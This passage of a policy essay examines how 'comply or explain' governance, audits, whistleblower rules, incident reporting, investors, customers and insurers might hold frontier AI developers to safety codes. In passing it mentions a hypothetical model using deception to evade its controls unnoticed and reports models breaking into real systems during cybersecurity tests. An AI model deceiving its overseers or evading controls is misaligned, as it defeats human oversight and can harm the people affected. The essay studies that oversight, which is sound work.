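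The company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial reporting, so the auditor may not be independent. Coloroll and Polly Peck, whose collapses led to the Cadbury Code, both had auditors. Governments could reduce this conflict of interest by licensing auditors, limiting how long one firm may serve the same developer, or charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors themselves.

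Whistleblowers can reveal what no document records, such as an order to stop testing before the results got worse. Kodama and Chen describe two layers of protection in California. Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Any employee based in California may report a suspected breach of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework and false statements about catastrophic risk. In the EU, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

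These laws protect reports to authorities and some colleagues. They offer much less protection to an employee who goes to a newspaper, so the public may never hear of a report. Protection from dismissal also helps less if only five people knew about the test, since the employer can guess who spoke. The whistleblower suffers most of the harm, losing friends and career prospects and sometimes paying legal fees, although Kodama and Chen point out that many lawyers in this field offer free advice. Reports are therefore likely to be few, and a lack of them proves very little about whether companies comply.

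Incident reports show where safeguards have failed. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. Signatories of the EU Code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, and must later submit a root-cause analysis. If a developer claims that its monitoring works and then reports that a model used deception to get around its controls and went unnoticed for weeks, the authorities have good reason to doubt the claim.

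Developers investigate their own incidents, at their own expense, and decide whether an event was serious enough to report. If a developer skips a test and no harm results, that does not count as an incident. California also excludes deceptive behaviour that appears in tests designed to provoke it, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests. Californian law exempts the reports from public records requests, so outsiders will mostly see anonymised totals. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have looked, and the same is true of states that send blank returns to ICAO.

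Settling the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex would have taken more than one of these checks. Outside evaluators could have tested whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, but not determined what the disputed rule meant. An auditor with access to drafts and messages from early 2025 might have found out what the rule was intended to mean, and if the records were unclear, staff who had worked on the framework could have told the Attorney General what they remembered. Incident reports would have helped only if the model had caused serious trouble. The auditor would also have had to notice that the safeguards were missing, which was easy only because OpenAI had disclosed it.

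## What makes an explanation informative rather than boilerplate

When a company honestly declares that it has departed from its code, investors still need to know why before they can judge the decision. Companies have mostly been bad at telling them.

### Five things an explanation should contain

EU law requires listed companies to give their reasons for departing from a corporate governance code. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance* (2014) is non-binding guidance on what those reasons should contain. For each provision that a company departs from, it should:

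1. explain how it has departed;
2. give its reasons;
3. describe how it took the decision;
4. say when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary;
5. where applicable, describe what it does instead and how this achieves the aim of the provision or the code, or otherwise contributes to good governance.

Explaining how the company departed shows the size of the departure, since a chair three months past the UK's nine-year limit and one eleven years past it both depart from Provision 19. An account of the decision can show whether independent directors examined it or the person who benefited pushed it through. A date for complying lets readers check later whether the company did so. Describing what the company does instead is usually the hardest part, because the company has to work out what the provision is for. The Commission also asks companies to avoid standardised language and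 to refer to their own size, structure or ownership.

The FRC's March 2026 guidance for British companies has a similar list. It leaves out how the company took the decision, but adds the risks of departing from the code and what the company is doing about them. This would be especially useful for AI, where risk is the main reason anyone wants an explanation.

The FRC reprints an explanation from the engine maker Rolls-Royce as a model. The Code recommends that the chair of the committee on executive pay should already have served on such a committee for at least twelve months. Irene Dorner took over the Rolls-Royce committee in January 2020 after only five months, because the previous chair had left the board to concentrate on other commitments. Rolls-Royce pointed out that Dorner had attended six of the committee's meetings since joining the board, had four years' experience on the audit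 committee, and had once managed human resources for 55,000 unionised staff at HSBC.

A shareholder could check most of this. But the explanation is incomplete by the Commission's list, because Rolls-Royce did not say how the board chose Dorner or whether a director with twelve months' service was available. If one was, the case for departing is much weaker.

### How often companies give a specific reason

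Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that those departing from the Combined Code, a successor to the Cadbury Code, often gave standard explanations. An earlier version, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), gives the detailed figures. The researchers checked 1,286 sets of annual disclosures against eight of the code's provisions and found 1,576 departures, about 15% of the cases they checked.

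An explanation counted as specific if it contained verifiable details of the company's own circumstances, and as general if it did not. Of every ten departures, roughly two had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one.

Two companies that departed from the same provision illustrate the difference. The Combined Code recommended naming a senior independent director to whom people could take concerns about the chair. In 1998 the engineering group BBA explained that it had not named one because three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board should have time to settle before choosing. A year later, the news company Reuters wrote that it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present". BBA's explanation would have been false for most companies, but any company could have used Reuters's.

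A specific explanation can still be unconvincing. The Combined Code favoured notice periods of a year or less for executives, because longer ones make executives expensive to dismiss. In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline explained that one-year contracts would not give its intellectual property enough protection. It also disclosed that the company had to give executives 24 months' notice, while they had to give it only 12. A shareholder could ask how the company's 24-month notice period protected intellectual property, since it mainly affects how much a dismissed executive receives. The shareholder could ask this only because GlaxoSmithKline had disclosed its reason and the figures.

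Faure-Grimaud and colleagues counted this as a good explanation because they did not judge whether reasons made business sense. They acknowledged that this made their count optimistic. Fewer than two in ten departures therefore probably came with a reason that would have persuaded an informed investor.

The quality of explanations also depended on which provision a company departed from. Over 40% of companies without a senior independent director gave a specific reason, compared with 14% of those that departed from the provision on nomination committees, which propose new directors. Companies gave quite varied reasons for not naming a senior independent director, such as the risk of dividing the board. Those that departed from the provision on pay committees often just asserted that following it would not be in the company's interest.

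Companies that departed from the provisions on how many non-executive directors a board should have, and how many of those should be independent, were more likely to give no reason than a specific one. By 2004, at least 95% of companies complied with these provisions, so Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested that little would be lost by making them compulsory. Drafters of an AI code could likewise allow departures where developers really differ, as with monitoring the misuse of a model whose weights are public, and consider a fixed rule where nobody can think of a good reason to depart.

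The record elsewhere in Europe was also poor. The *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, which the advisory firm RiskMetrics led for the European Commission in 2009, examined 270 listed companies in 18 member states. The Commission reported in a 2011 consultation paper that companies had not sufficiently explained over 60% of their departures. This figure covers departures with no explanation and those with only a general or limited one. It looks slightly better than the British result, but the two studies may have set different standards for an adequate explanation.

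The latest evidence is less exact. In November 2026 the FRC reported that some of the 39 companies in its sample that departed from the Code had clearly explained their reasons, the risks, how they were reducing those risks and whether the arrangement was temporary. It called the quality of explanations inconsistent overall and still in need of improvement. The FRC's announcement did not give the number of missing, stock and specific explanations, so readers cannot tell from it whether companies explain departures better now than in 2004.

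### Whether pressure from regulators helped

British companies have continued to give poor explanations despite warnings and guidance from the FRC. Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*, reported that the FRC's chairman, Win Bischoff, had announced closer scrutiny of companies' explanations. In February 2021 the FRC published guidance on how to write good explanations. Yet according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*, the regulator's 2023 review still found unexplained departures, some of them in reports that gave only a timetable for complying. In 2024 the FRC again found that explanations were often vague and lacked a clear rationale.

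The 2024 review also includes a rare count of what 26 companies disclosed about returning to compliance. Eleven had returned during the year. Of the other fifteen, three gave a date, three promised to comply without giving one, and nine did not say whether they would comply. Some of the nine may have intended to depart permanently, which the Code allows, but a reader could not tell.

A year later, the FRC (2025) reported that companies were increasingly giving clear, meaningful explanations that fitted their own context. This may partly reflect which companies were still departing. The number of companies in the FRC's sample that disclosed a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, mainly because of the changes to executives' pensions. If the companies that started complying had given worse explanations than the rest, the average would have risen even if no company's explanations had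 improved.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found this effect in their data. The share of specific explanations rose after 2001, around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but individual companies' explanations did not improve. Instead, companies with poor explanations moved to compliance faster than those with good ones. Suppose ten companies depart from a provision and two explain themselves well. If five of the other eight start complying, the share of good explanations doubles from 20% to 40%, although the same two companies wrote them.

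In 2011 the European Commission saw slow improvement in many member states and credited the educational work of stock exchanges, market authorities and other bodies. It thought many companies had misunderstood what kind of explanation they had to give. The 2014 Recommendation tried to provide clearer instructions, which should help with that problem.

Pressure from the FRC seems to have done more to make companies admit departures than to make them explain departures well. This is unsurprising. The FRC can establish from an annual report that a chair has served for twelve years, and the company cannot easily dispute it. But the FRC leaves investors to judge whether the company had a good enough reason for keeping that chair.

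### Why companies write boilerplate

A specific explanation is riskier to write than a vague one. Anyone can notice if a board says it will appoint a new chair by June and then doesn't, but nobody can disprove a statement that it is keeping the matter under review. Cautious lawyers therefore tend to remove dates, figures and names from drafts. This creates a conflict between two of the conditions comply or explain depends on. Tougher penalties for false statements should make declarations more truthful, but they also give companies a reason to write explanations too vague to be proved false.

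AI developers have more to fear from a specific explanation than most companies do. They may face lawsuits if a model later causes harm, and a sentence such as "we knew our tests were weaker in this area" would help the plaintiff. A law could reduce this fear by limiting how far courts can use an honest explanation against the developer that gave it, but it should not let a developer escape liability for a reckless release by describing it frankly.

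Some companies may prefer to explain themselves in private. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues considered whether a company with a poor published explanation might have given its largest shareholders a better one in conversation. They thought such a company could publish the same reasons at almost no extra cost, and that telling only some shareholders carried legal risks.

Copying an explanation is easier than writing one, and it feels safer because nobody objected to the wording last time. Most companies in the 1998–2004 sample kept the same type of explanation until they switched to compliance. In 2024 the FRC found that a few companies described how they applied the Code by copying parts of it.

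A regulator's own examples can also become stock wording. The Code recommends that someone from outside the company review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) contrasts two explanations for not doing so. In the weak one, the company reports that it used an anonymous internal questionnaire and considered this sufficient. In the stronger one, the company explains that the outside review was due in 2021, but so many directors had changed since then that its nomination committee decided each year that a review would be of limited benefit. The company also describes its internal evaluations and promises to decide on the best method for 2025.

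The stronger explanation is much more informative, but it doesn't commit the company to ever having an outside review. Another board could reuse it for as long as its directors keep leaving, even though frequent departures are arguably a good reason to bring in an outside reviewer.

Companies also write explanations with their readers in mind. In a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times*, quoted by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not having "a full set of ticked boxes". In 2011 investors and companies told the European Commission that proxy advisers did not take enough account of each company's circumstances.

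ISS, one of the largest proxy advisers, describes its approach differently. In *The FRC’s Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting*, Inchley writes for the firm that its British voting recommendations are often based on the quality of a company's explanation. ISS has an obvious interest in presenting itself this way, but both accounts could be true. If an adviser normally recommends voting against a departure but makes exceptions for good reasons, a board can avoid uncertainty by complying, because it cannot be sure in advance that its reasons for departing will be good enough.

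Finally, some companies have no good reason to give. If a board departed from a provision because its chief executive wanted it to, better guidance on writing explanations will not help. In the whole 1998–2004 sample, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one company that stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific, verifiable reason for something more than a temporary disruption. Most gave no explanation.

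### Complying to avoid explaining

A company may also follow a provision that doesn't suit it because complying is less trouble than explaining a departure. The FRC (2026) believes that this happens in Britain, and the European Commission accepts that a company can sometimes govern itself more effectively by departing from a provision. It is very hard to measure how often companies comply reluctantly, because their annual reports look the same as those of companies that the provision suits.

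Companies in the 1998–2004 sample typically went from a poor explanation to compliance without first trying a better explanation. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues took this as evidence that any pressure on these companies was to comply, not to explain themselves better. But many of the companies may have started complying because the Code's provisions suited them. The share of the sample following all eight provisions rose from less than 10% in 1998 to 56% by 2004, but these figures don't show how many of those companies should not have complied in full.

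Departures rose in the FRC's latest sample, possibly because its March guidance to investors had made boards less afraid to explain. However, many boards would have settled their arrangements before March, and 2026 was the first year the FRC reviewed reports against the revised Code. The FRC also found slightly more departures among smaller companies, which one would expect if those companies were using the rule as the Cadbury Committee intended.

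AI developers could make the same mistake in a way that harms others. Suppose a code calls for four weeks of outside testing before every release, and a developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators finished testing last month. It has a good reason to skip most of the testing, but it expects headlines about a skipped safety test, so it books the full four weeks. The evaluator has only a few specialists in biological weapons, so another developer's much more capable model gets a hurried examination, even though both developers have complied with the code.

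Even so, regulators should probably tolerate more unnecessary compliance in AI than in corporate governance. A redundant test wastes money and evaluators' time, whereas skipping a necessary one could contribute to a disaster. The FRC can encourage departures with less risk because a badly chosen chair mostly harms the company's own investors and staff.

### An invented example, scored

Suppose that a developer has signed a code with the testing provision from the redrafted Hiroshima action, which calls for four weeks of independent testing in three areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The developer releases its new model, Model 4, without any outside testing. The developer, the model and both explanations below are invented. The first explanation is boilerplate:

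> Safety is central to everything we do. Given the strength of our internal testing, we concluded that independent external testing was unnecessary for this release. We follow developments in the field closely and keep our approach under review.

The second is adequate:

> No independent evaluator tested Model 4 before we released it on 3 March. The evaluator we had booked withdrew on 20 January, and the two others we approached could not start before April. We chose not to wait because we had promised the model to customers by early March and expected to lose several of them to competitors if we were late. Our head of safety advised waiting. The chief executive decided to go ahead, and the board's risk committee approved the decision on 24 February by four votes to one. Twelve of our staff who had not worked on Model 4 spent four weeks running the tests that the evaluator had planned. They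 report to the same management as the people who built it, so their testing was not independent. It was also less thorough in one of the three areas that the code covers, and we have given the details to the public authority in a confidential annex. Until an outside evaluator has finished, we are offering the model only to 60 business customers whose identities we have checked. An evaluator will start on 7 April and finish by 5 May. If the testing is not complete by 31 May, we will withdraw the model.

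The table scores each explanation on the Commission's five elements. A 0 means the developer gave no information or used wording that would fit any developer, a 1 means it gave specific information with an important gap, and a 2 means it gave enough for a reader to judge.

| Element | Boilerplate | Adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How it departed | 1: no outside testing, but no detail on what was missing | 2: no outside testing in any of the three areas before 3 March |
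| Why | 0: any developer could praise its own testing | 2: no evaluator free before April, and customers waiting |
| How it took the decision | 0: only "we concluded" | 2: who advised, who decided and how the committee voted |
| When it will comply | 0: only "under review" | 2: dates for the testing and for withdrawing the model |
| What it does instead | 0: unspecified "internal testing" | 1: internal tests and limited access, but no independence |
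| Total | 1 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

Despite the high score, reviewers could disagree about whether the developer was right to release the model. One might conclude that it put its contracts ahead of safety, against the advice of its head of safety. Another might think that two months of use by 60 identified customers was a small enough risk. Either could point to particular facts, ask the developer about them and check in May whether it had kept its promise. A reviewer who had only the boilerplate couldn't tell whether the developer had tried to find an evaluator.

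Few developers would volunteer the second explanation, because journalists would focus on the overruled head of safety and the split vote. If a code required such details, executives might also stop asking for advice in writing, knowing they would have to publish it. The code could limit this by requiring the head of safety to give a written recommendation before every release, whether or not executives ask for one.

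A scoring system is also easy to game if the reviewer only checks that each element is present. The developer could add to its boilerplate that "senior leadership took this decision through our established governance process" and that it "will resume external testing as soon as practicable". It would then have something under every heading while revealing almost nothing new. The reviewer has to consider whether another developer could have written each sentence, which takes more time and knowledge than counting headings.

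### What a developer could keep confidential

Some facts behind the second explanation would help an attacker. If the developer named the area it had tested less thoroughly, people who wanted to misuse the model would know where to start. The same goes for the dangerous tasks at which the model partly succeeded and for any methods that got past its safeguards. The reason the first evaluator withdrew might also be sensitive, for example if hackers had broken into the evaluator's systems and it had not yet repaired them.

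Most of the explanation might embarrass the developer, but it would not help anyone build a weapon. This includes the risk committee's four-to-one vote, the customers' impatience and the plan to begin outside testing in April. The developer should publish these facts, along with the restrictions on who can use the model.

Under the redrafted action, the developer would file the dangerous facts with a public authority in a confidential annex on the day of release. For each fact, the developer would identify the part of the public statement that omits it, explain how publishing it could help someone cause harm, and estimate when that danger would pass. The public statement would indicate roughly what was missing, as the second explanation does for the weaker testing.

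The authority's specialists would then check whether each fact was dangerous to publish and whether the public statement was misleading without it. If the developer had put the committee's vote in the annex, they would tell it to publish the vote. If the annex showed that the developer had barely tested for chemical weapons, they would tell it to replace "less thorough" with a more accurate description. Once the developer had fixed a weakness, it would normally publish that part of the annex too.

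Under California's SB 53, the developer keeps the unredacted text. With the annex, an outsider would read the redacted facts soon enough after the release to act on them.

This would also create an archive of the weaknesses of every leading AI model, which would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The authority could reduce the danger by leaving the most sensitive details, such as the exact instructions that defeated a safeguard, on the developer's premises and sending its staff to read them there. The public would also have to trust the authority to read the annexes critically. To give people some basis for that trust, the authority could publish each year how many annexes it had received and how often it had told a developer to make something public.

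## Whether investors, customers and the public punish poor explanations

A good explanation constrains a company only if someone reads it and can penalise the company for a bad decision. The UK Code leaves both to shareholders.

A shareholder who finds an explanation weak can accept it, press the board in private, vote against directors at the annual meeting, or sell. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of the executives' own shares. In theory, the board gives in to private pressure because it fears the votes and the selling. The theory is hard to test because a year without protest votes or heavy selling could mean that private pressure worked or that investors didn't read the report.

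### What investors did with explanations

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, examined British companies that departed from the Combined Code year after year, and found that investors tolerated the departures while financial results were good. Investors seem to have relied on results instead of judging the companies' reasons. This saves time, but a company can prosper for years with nobody supervising its chief executive, and by the time results deteriorate the damage has happened. The shortcut would be worse for AI, because a developer that skips tests to release sooner may well report better financial results than its rivals.

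Canadian evidence is more favourable. Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, scored boards on the 47 best practices in Canada's code to see whether companies used their freedom to choose the practices that suited them. The results suggest that markets can value well-chosen departures from the code. They are weaker evidence that investors read the explanations, because a well-run company might choose its practices sensibly but be worth more for other reasons.

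Bakke, Field and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian comply-or-explain rule on women on boards. After companies began to disclose, investors contacted them more often and increasingly voted against boards with few women. Shares in the companies that the rule was most likely to affect also did better than the wider market would predict. So investors can punish companies that depart from a recommended practice. But these investors were responding to a figure that anyone can read quickly, and a board with few women may have lost votes even if it had excellent reasons.

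Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, argue for abolishing both the UK Code and its comply-or-explain rule, partly because much of the Code is now irrelevant while expectations of disclosure and compliance have grown.

### Why reading does not pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund manager holds 2% of a company worth £1 billion, and that careful pressure on the board would raise the company's value by 0.5%, or £5 million. The manager's clients would gain £100,000. If the manager charges them 0.1% a year, it would earn an extra £100 a year, which is less than a morning of an analyst's time costs. The other shareholders would get the remaining £4.9 million without doing anything. Index funds also cannot easily threaten to sell, because they hold every company in a market.

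The FRC tried to counter this in 2010 with the UK Stewardship Code, which asked fund managers and other institutional investors to monitor companies, engage with them and disclose how they vote. This was also a comply-or-explain code, and many investors signed it and published stock policy statements, much as companies had done under their own code. In 2016 the FRC sorted nearly 300 signatories into tiers by the quality of their statements, and about 20 in the lowest tier later left the list. In 2018 John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government, concluded that the code did not work in practice because it concentrated on policies rather than outcomes. He thought the government should consider abolishing it if it kept producing boilerplate.

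The FRC rewrote the UK Stewardship Code for 2020. Signatories had to report each year on their actions and the results, and the FRC began to assess the reports itself. In the first round it accepted 125 of 189 applicants. Some of the others may have engaged well with companies but reported it badly, and investors complained that reporting took time away from monitoring companies. A lighter version of the code has applied since January 2026. Still, many professional investors could not show a regulator what their engagement had achieved.

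### Who owns the frontier developers

Shareholders of most leading AI developers have less power than Vistry's, because founders or a non-profit control the important votes.

| Developer | Listed by December 2026? | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | No | A non-profit foundation appoints the board; Microsoft and others hold large stakes |
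| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | Alphabet's two founders, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Mistral | No | Founders and private investors |
| DeepSeek | No | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |

ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a listing. By September, its chief executive was calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Even if OpenAI listed in New York, it would not take on a duty like Vistry's, because the United States has no general equivalent of the UK Code.

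In 2024, outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta proposed that each company report annually on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Both boards objected, and both proposals failed, each with less than a fifth of the votes. Insiders control both companies, so the proposals would have failed even if every outside shareholder had supported them. A large protest vote can still embarrass a board, but these boards could safely ignore the outsiders' votes.

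### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus gives shareholders the fullest account yet from a frontier developer of how safety might affect their money.

About 30% of Anthropic's IPO filing concerns risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an admission that models may improve faster than the company can develop and check safety measures. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the same filing played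 down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both readings are fair, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than what some of Anthropic's own staff have said in public.

Definite promises are harder to find. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes the release process set out in the filing. A specialist team analyses whether each new model could help cyberattackers, a board committee helps oversee safety, and Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold the model. A shareholder could not easily catch Anthropic departing from this process, because deciding case by case does not commit it to any particular decision.

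Anthropic's separate safety policy is more specific about who decides, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judging whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. Sharma wants AI companies to name the person responsible for any override and record the reasons before release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". That is stricter than British comply or explain, which normally lets a board act first and give its reasons afterwards.

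Dissatisfied shareholders in Anthropic could not outvote the founders on general matters, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of those votes, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission and whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

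Sharma adds that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes continuously for a year, and keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. At the first day's share price, that stake would probably have cost more than $100 billion. Nobody who first bought in the IPO can qualify before November 2027. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offered shares for retail investors, who are the least likely to organise a group of that size or to read a 240,000-word filing.

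Securities law does give shareholders one strong right, to sue if a prospectus misleads them, but that right also encourages companies to list every conceivable danger and promise little. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

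Investors did not visibly punish the company for anything in the document. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and were still up about 14% that afternoon. Investors may have considered the risks and thought the company worth the price regardless. They had also known since February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, because Anthropic (2026) had announced the change and published its reasons. The share price is therefore weak evidence of whether they found those reasons convincing.

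### Customers

Business customers may have more influence than shareholders. They can test a model, read its documentation and ask questions before they sign, and they can leave later. Mills reports that Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly, while Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity. Sharma suggests that buyers negotiate the right to be notified when promised protections materially change, to have problems fixed and to exit the contract. Such a clause would give a customer an explanation whether or not the public received one.

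So far, customers appear to use their buying power mostly to protect themselves. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to its models being weaker than rivals', and mentions concerns about how one model retained data. Revenue still rose 45% in three months. A bank has reason to care about unreliable answers or leaked data, but it gains little from leaving a supplier that skipped a biological weapons test.

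In the best-documented confrontation between a developer and a customer, the customer wanted fewer safety restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused because this would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

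Anthropic explained its position clearly, and its government customer punished it anyway. It kept its limits but lost government business, and perhaps other customers nervous about the dispute. Another developer might have decided that the limits were not worth keeping.

### Insurers

An insurer would have to pay for an accident, so it has a better reason than most to read an explanation closely. It can demand confidential documents before it offers cover, then raise the price, exclude particular harms or refuse to insure. Nineteenth-century boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers, and some factory owners learned about safety from these inspections.

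Insurers could estimate the odds of a boiler explosion because boilers exploded often, but they have no claims history for an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could also be too large to insure. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover one.

Insurers have responded to this uncertainty mainly by trying to avoid covering AI risks, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to inspect it. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because they could not get enough cover. The shortage may have changed how the two companies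 planned to pay for lawsuits, but there was no sign that it changed how they tested models.

### Employees

Employees can read the test results and hear the arguments that an explanation leaves out. Anthropic gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy, though the company itself receives those reports. Employees can also refuse work, speak publicly or leave, and a developer cannot quickly replace its best researchers.

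OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 is probably the clearest case in AI of a poor explanation hurting those who gave it. The board said only that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. OpenAI reinstated him within five days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

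However, the directors' job was to restrain the company. Their statement gave staff no facts to weigh against their loyalty to Altman or their own financial interests, including a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A fuller explanation might not have saved the board, but it would have given employees reasons they could debate.

Individual protests have had less effect. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would turn such a warning into a risk factor for investors. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk seven weeks later, but the company had already discussed the subject for years, and the IPO went ahead.

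### Journalists and campaign groups

Reporters and campaigners see only what a company publishes or somebody leaks. They can't fine a developer or cancel a contract, so their influence depends on whether readers with more power respond.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI had no good defence of the practice. Altman apologised within days, and the company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The documents were easy to understand, and current staff had good reason to be angry because they would one day leave too.

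It is harder to force a developer to change when it can offer a plausible excuse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. When journalists asked about this, Google said the release was experimental and documentation would follow. About three weeks later it published a short document that several outside experts found thin. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had honoured them.

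The criticism may have led Google to publish the document sooner, though the company had already said it would publish one. Nobody involved had the authority to decide whether "experimental" was a good enough reason when the public was already using the model. Campaigners can take such a case to someone who does have that authority, as the Midas Project did with its complaint about OpenAI's coding model.

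### When a departure is good for the owners

Shareholders lose money when a company is badly run, but an unsafe model may mostly harm other people. Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic's prospectus for covering the risks AI poses to the company's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else.

Suppose that skipping a month of outside testing saves a developer $20 million and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so skipping the testing is bad for society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected cost is $10 million and its owners come out $10 million ahead. A shareholder who read a complete and honest explanation of the decision would still have a financial reason to approve it, so better explanations cannot fix this problem.

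In this example, the owners would want the test only if the developer bore more than a fifth of the harm. Defenders of market discipline expect legal liability, damage to reputation and difficulty recruiting staff to raise the developer's share above that level.

Liability could do so for accidents of moderate size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion, so the company could pay even for the accident in the example if a court ordered it to. But the victims might struggle to prove that the skipped test mattered if a criminal used the model or several models were involved. For the worst accidents, the company's size limits liability because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The owners of a $2 trillion company would bear at most a fifth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, even if every victim won in court.

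Reputational damage comes faster than a court ruling, but only for failures that people notice and can trace to one developer. Anthropic's disclosed break-ins during testing did not prevent a record IPO. A much worse accident would presumably drive customers away, but it would probably also reduce trust in rival developers and bring new regulation for all of them. Some of the reputational damage would therefore fall on careful rivals rather than on the developer that caused the accident.

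Pressure from recruitment can work before anyone is hurt. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Losing people like this is expensive. But the employees who care most about safety are the first to leave, and those who remain may object less the next time the company departs from a rule. Many of them also own shares, so they gain from an early release as other owners do.

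Some investors, such as pension funds, hold shares in thousands of companies. An AI disaster would hurt their other investments, so they might oppose a departure from the rules even if it benefits the developer's shareholders. They would still have to notice the problem, and founders would usually outvote them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered the objection by being public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This at least allows a board to choose the test in the example. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) cites experts who think the arrangement leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly.

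Delaware also requires public benefit corporations incorporated there, such as Anthropic, to issue a periodic statement on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results, and suggests a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders. Even a frank statement would put pressure on a company only if its readers could act on it. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over whether its directors properly balanced shareholders' returns against the interests of others, but someone harmed by the company's model cannot bring that suit without owning that much stock.

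## Financial supervisors as judges of explanations

Investors can rarely justify the cost of reading explanations closely. A public authority can pay staff to read them and may be able to punish bad ones. In European finance, national authorities must explain themselves to European bodies under two separate procedures. Credit-rating agencies worldwide once had a comply-or-explain code too, but nobody with power over them judged their explanations.

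### Two months to answer

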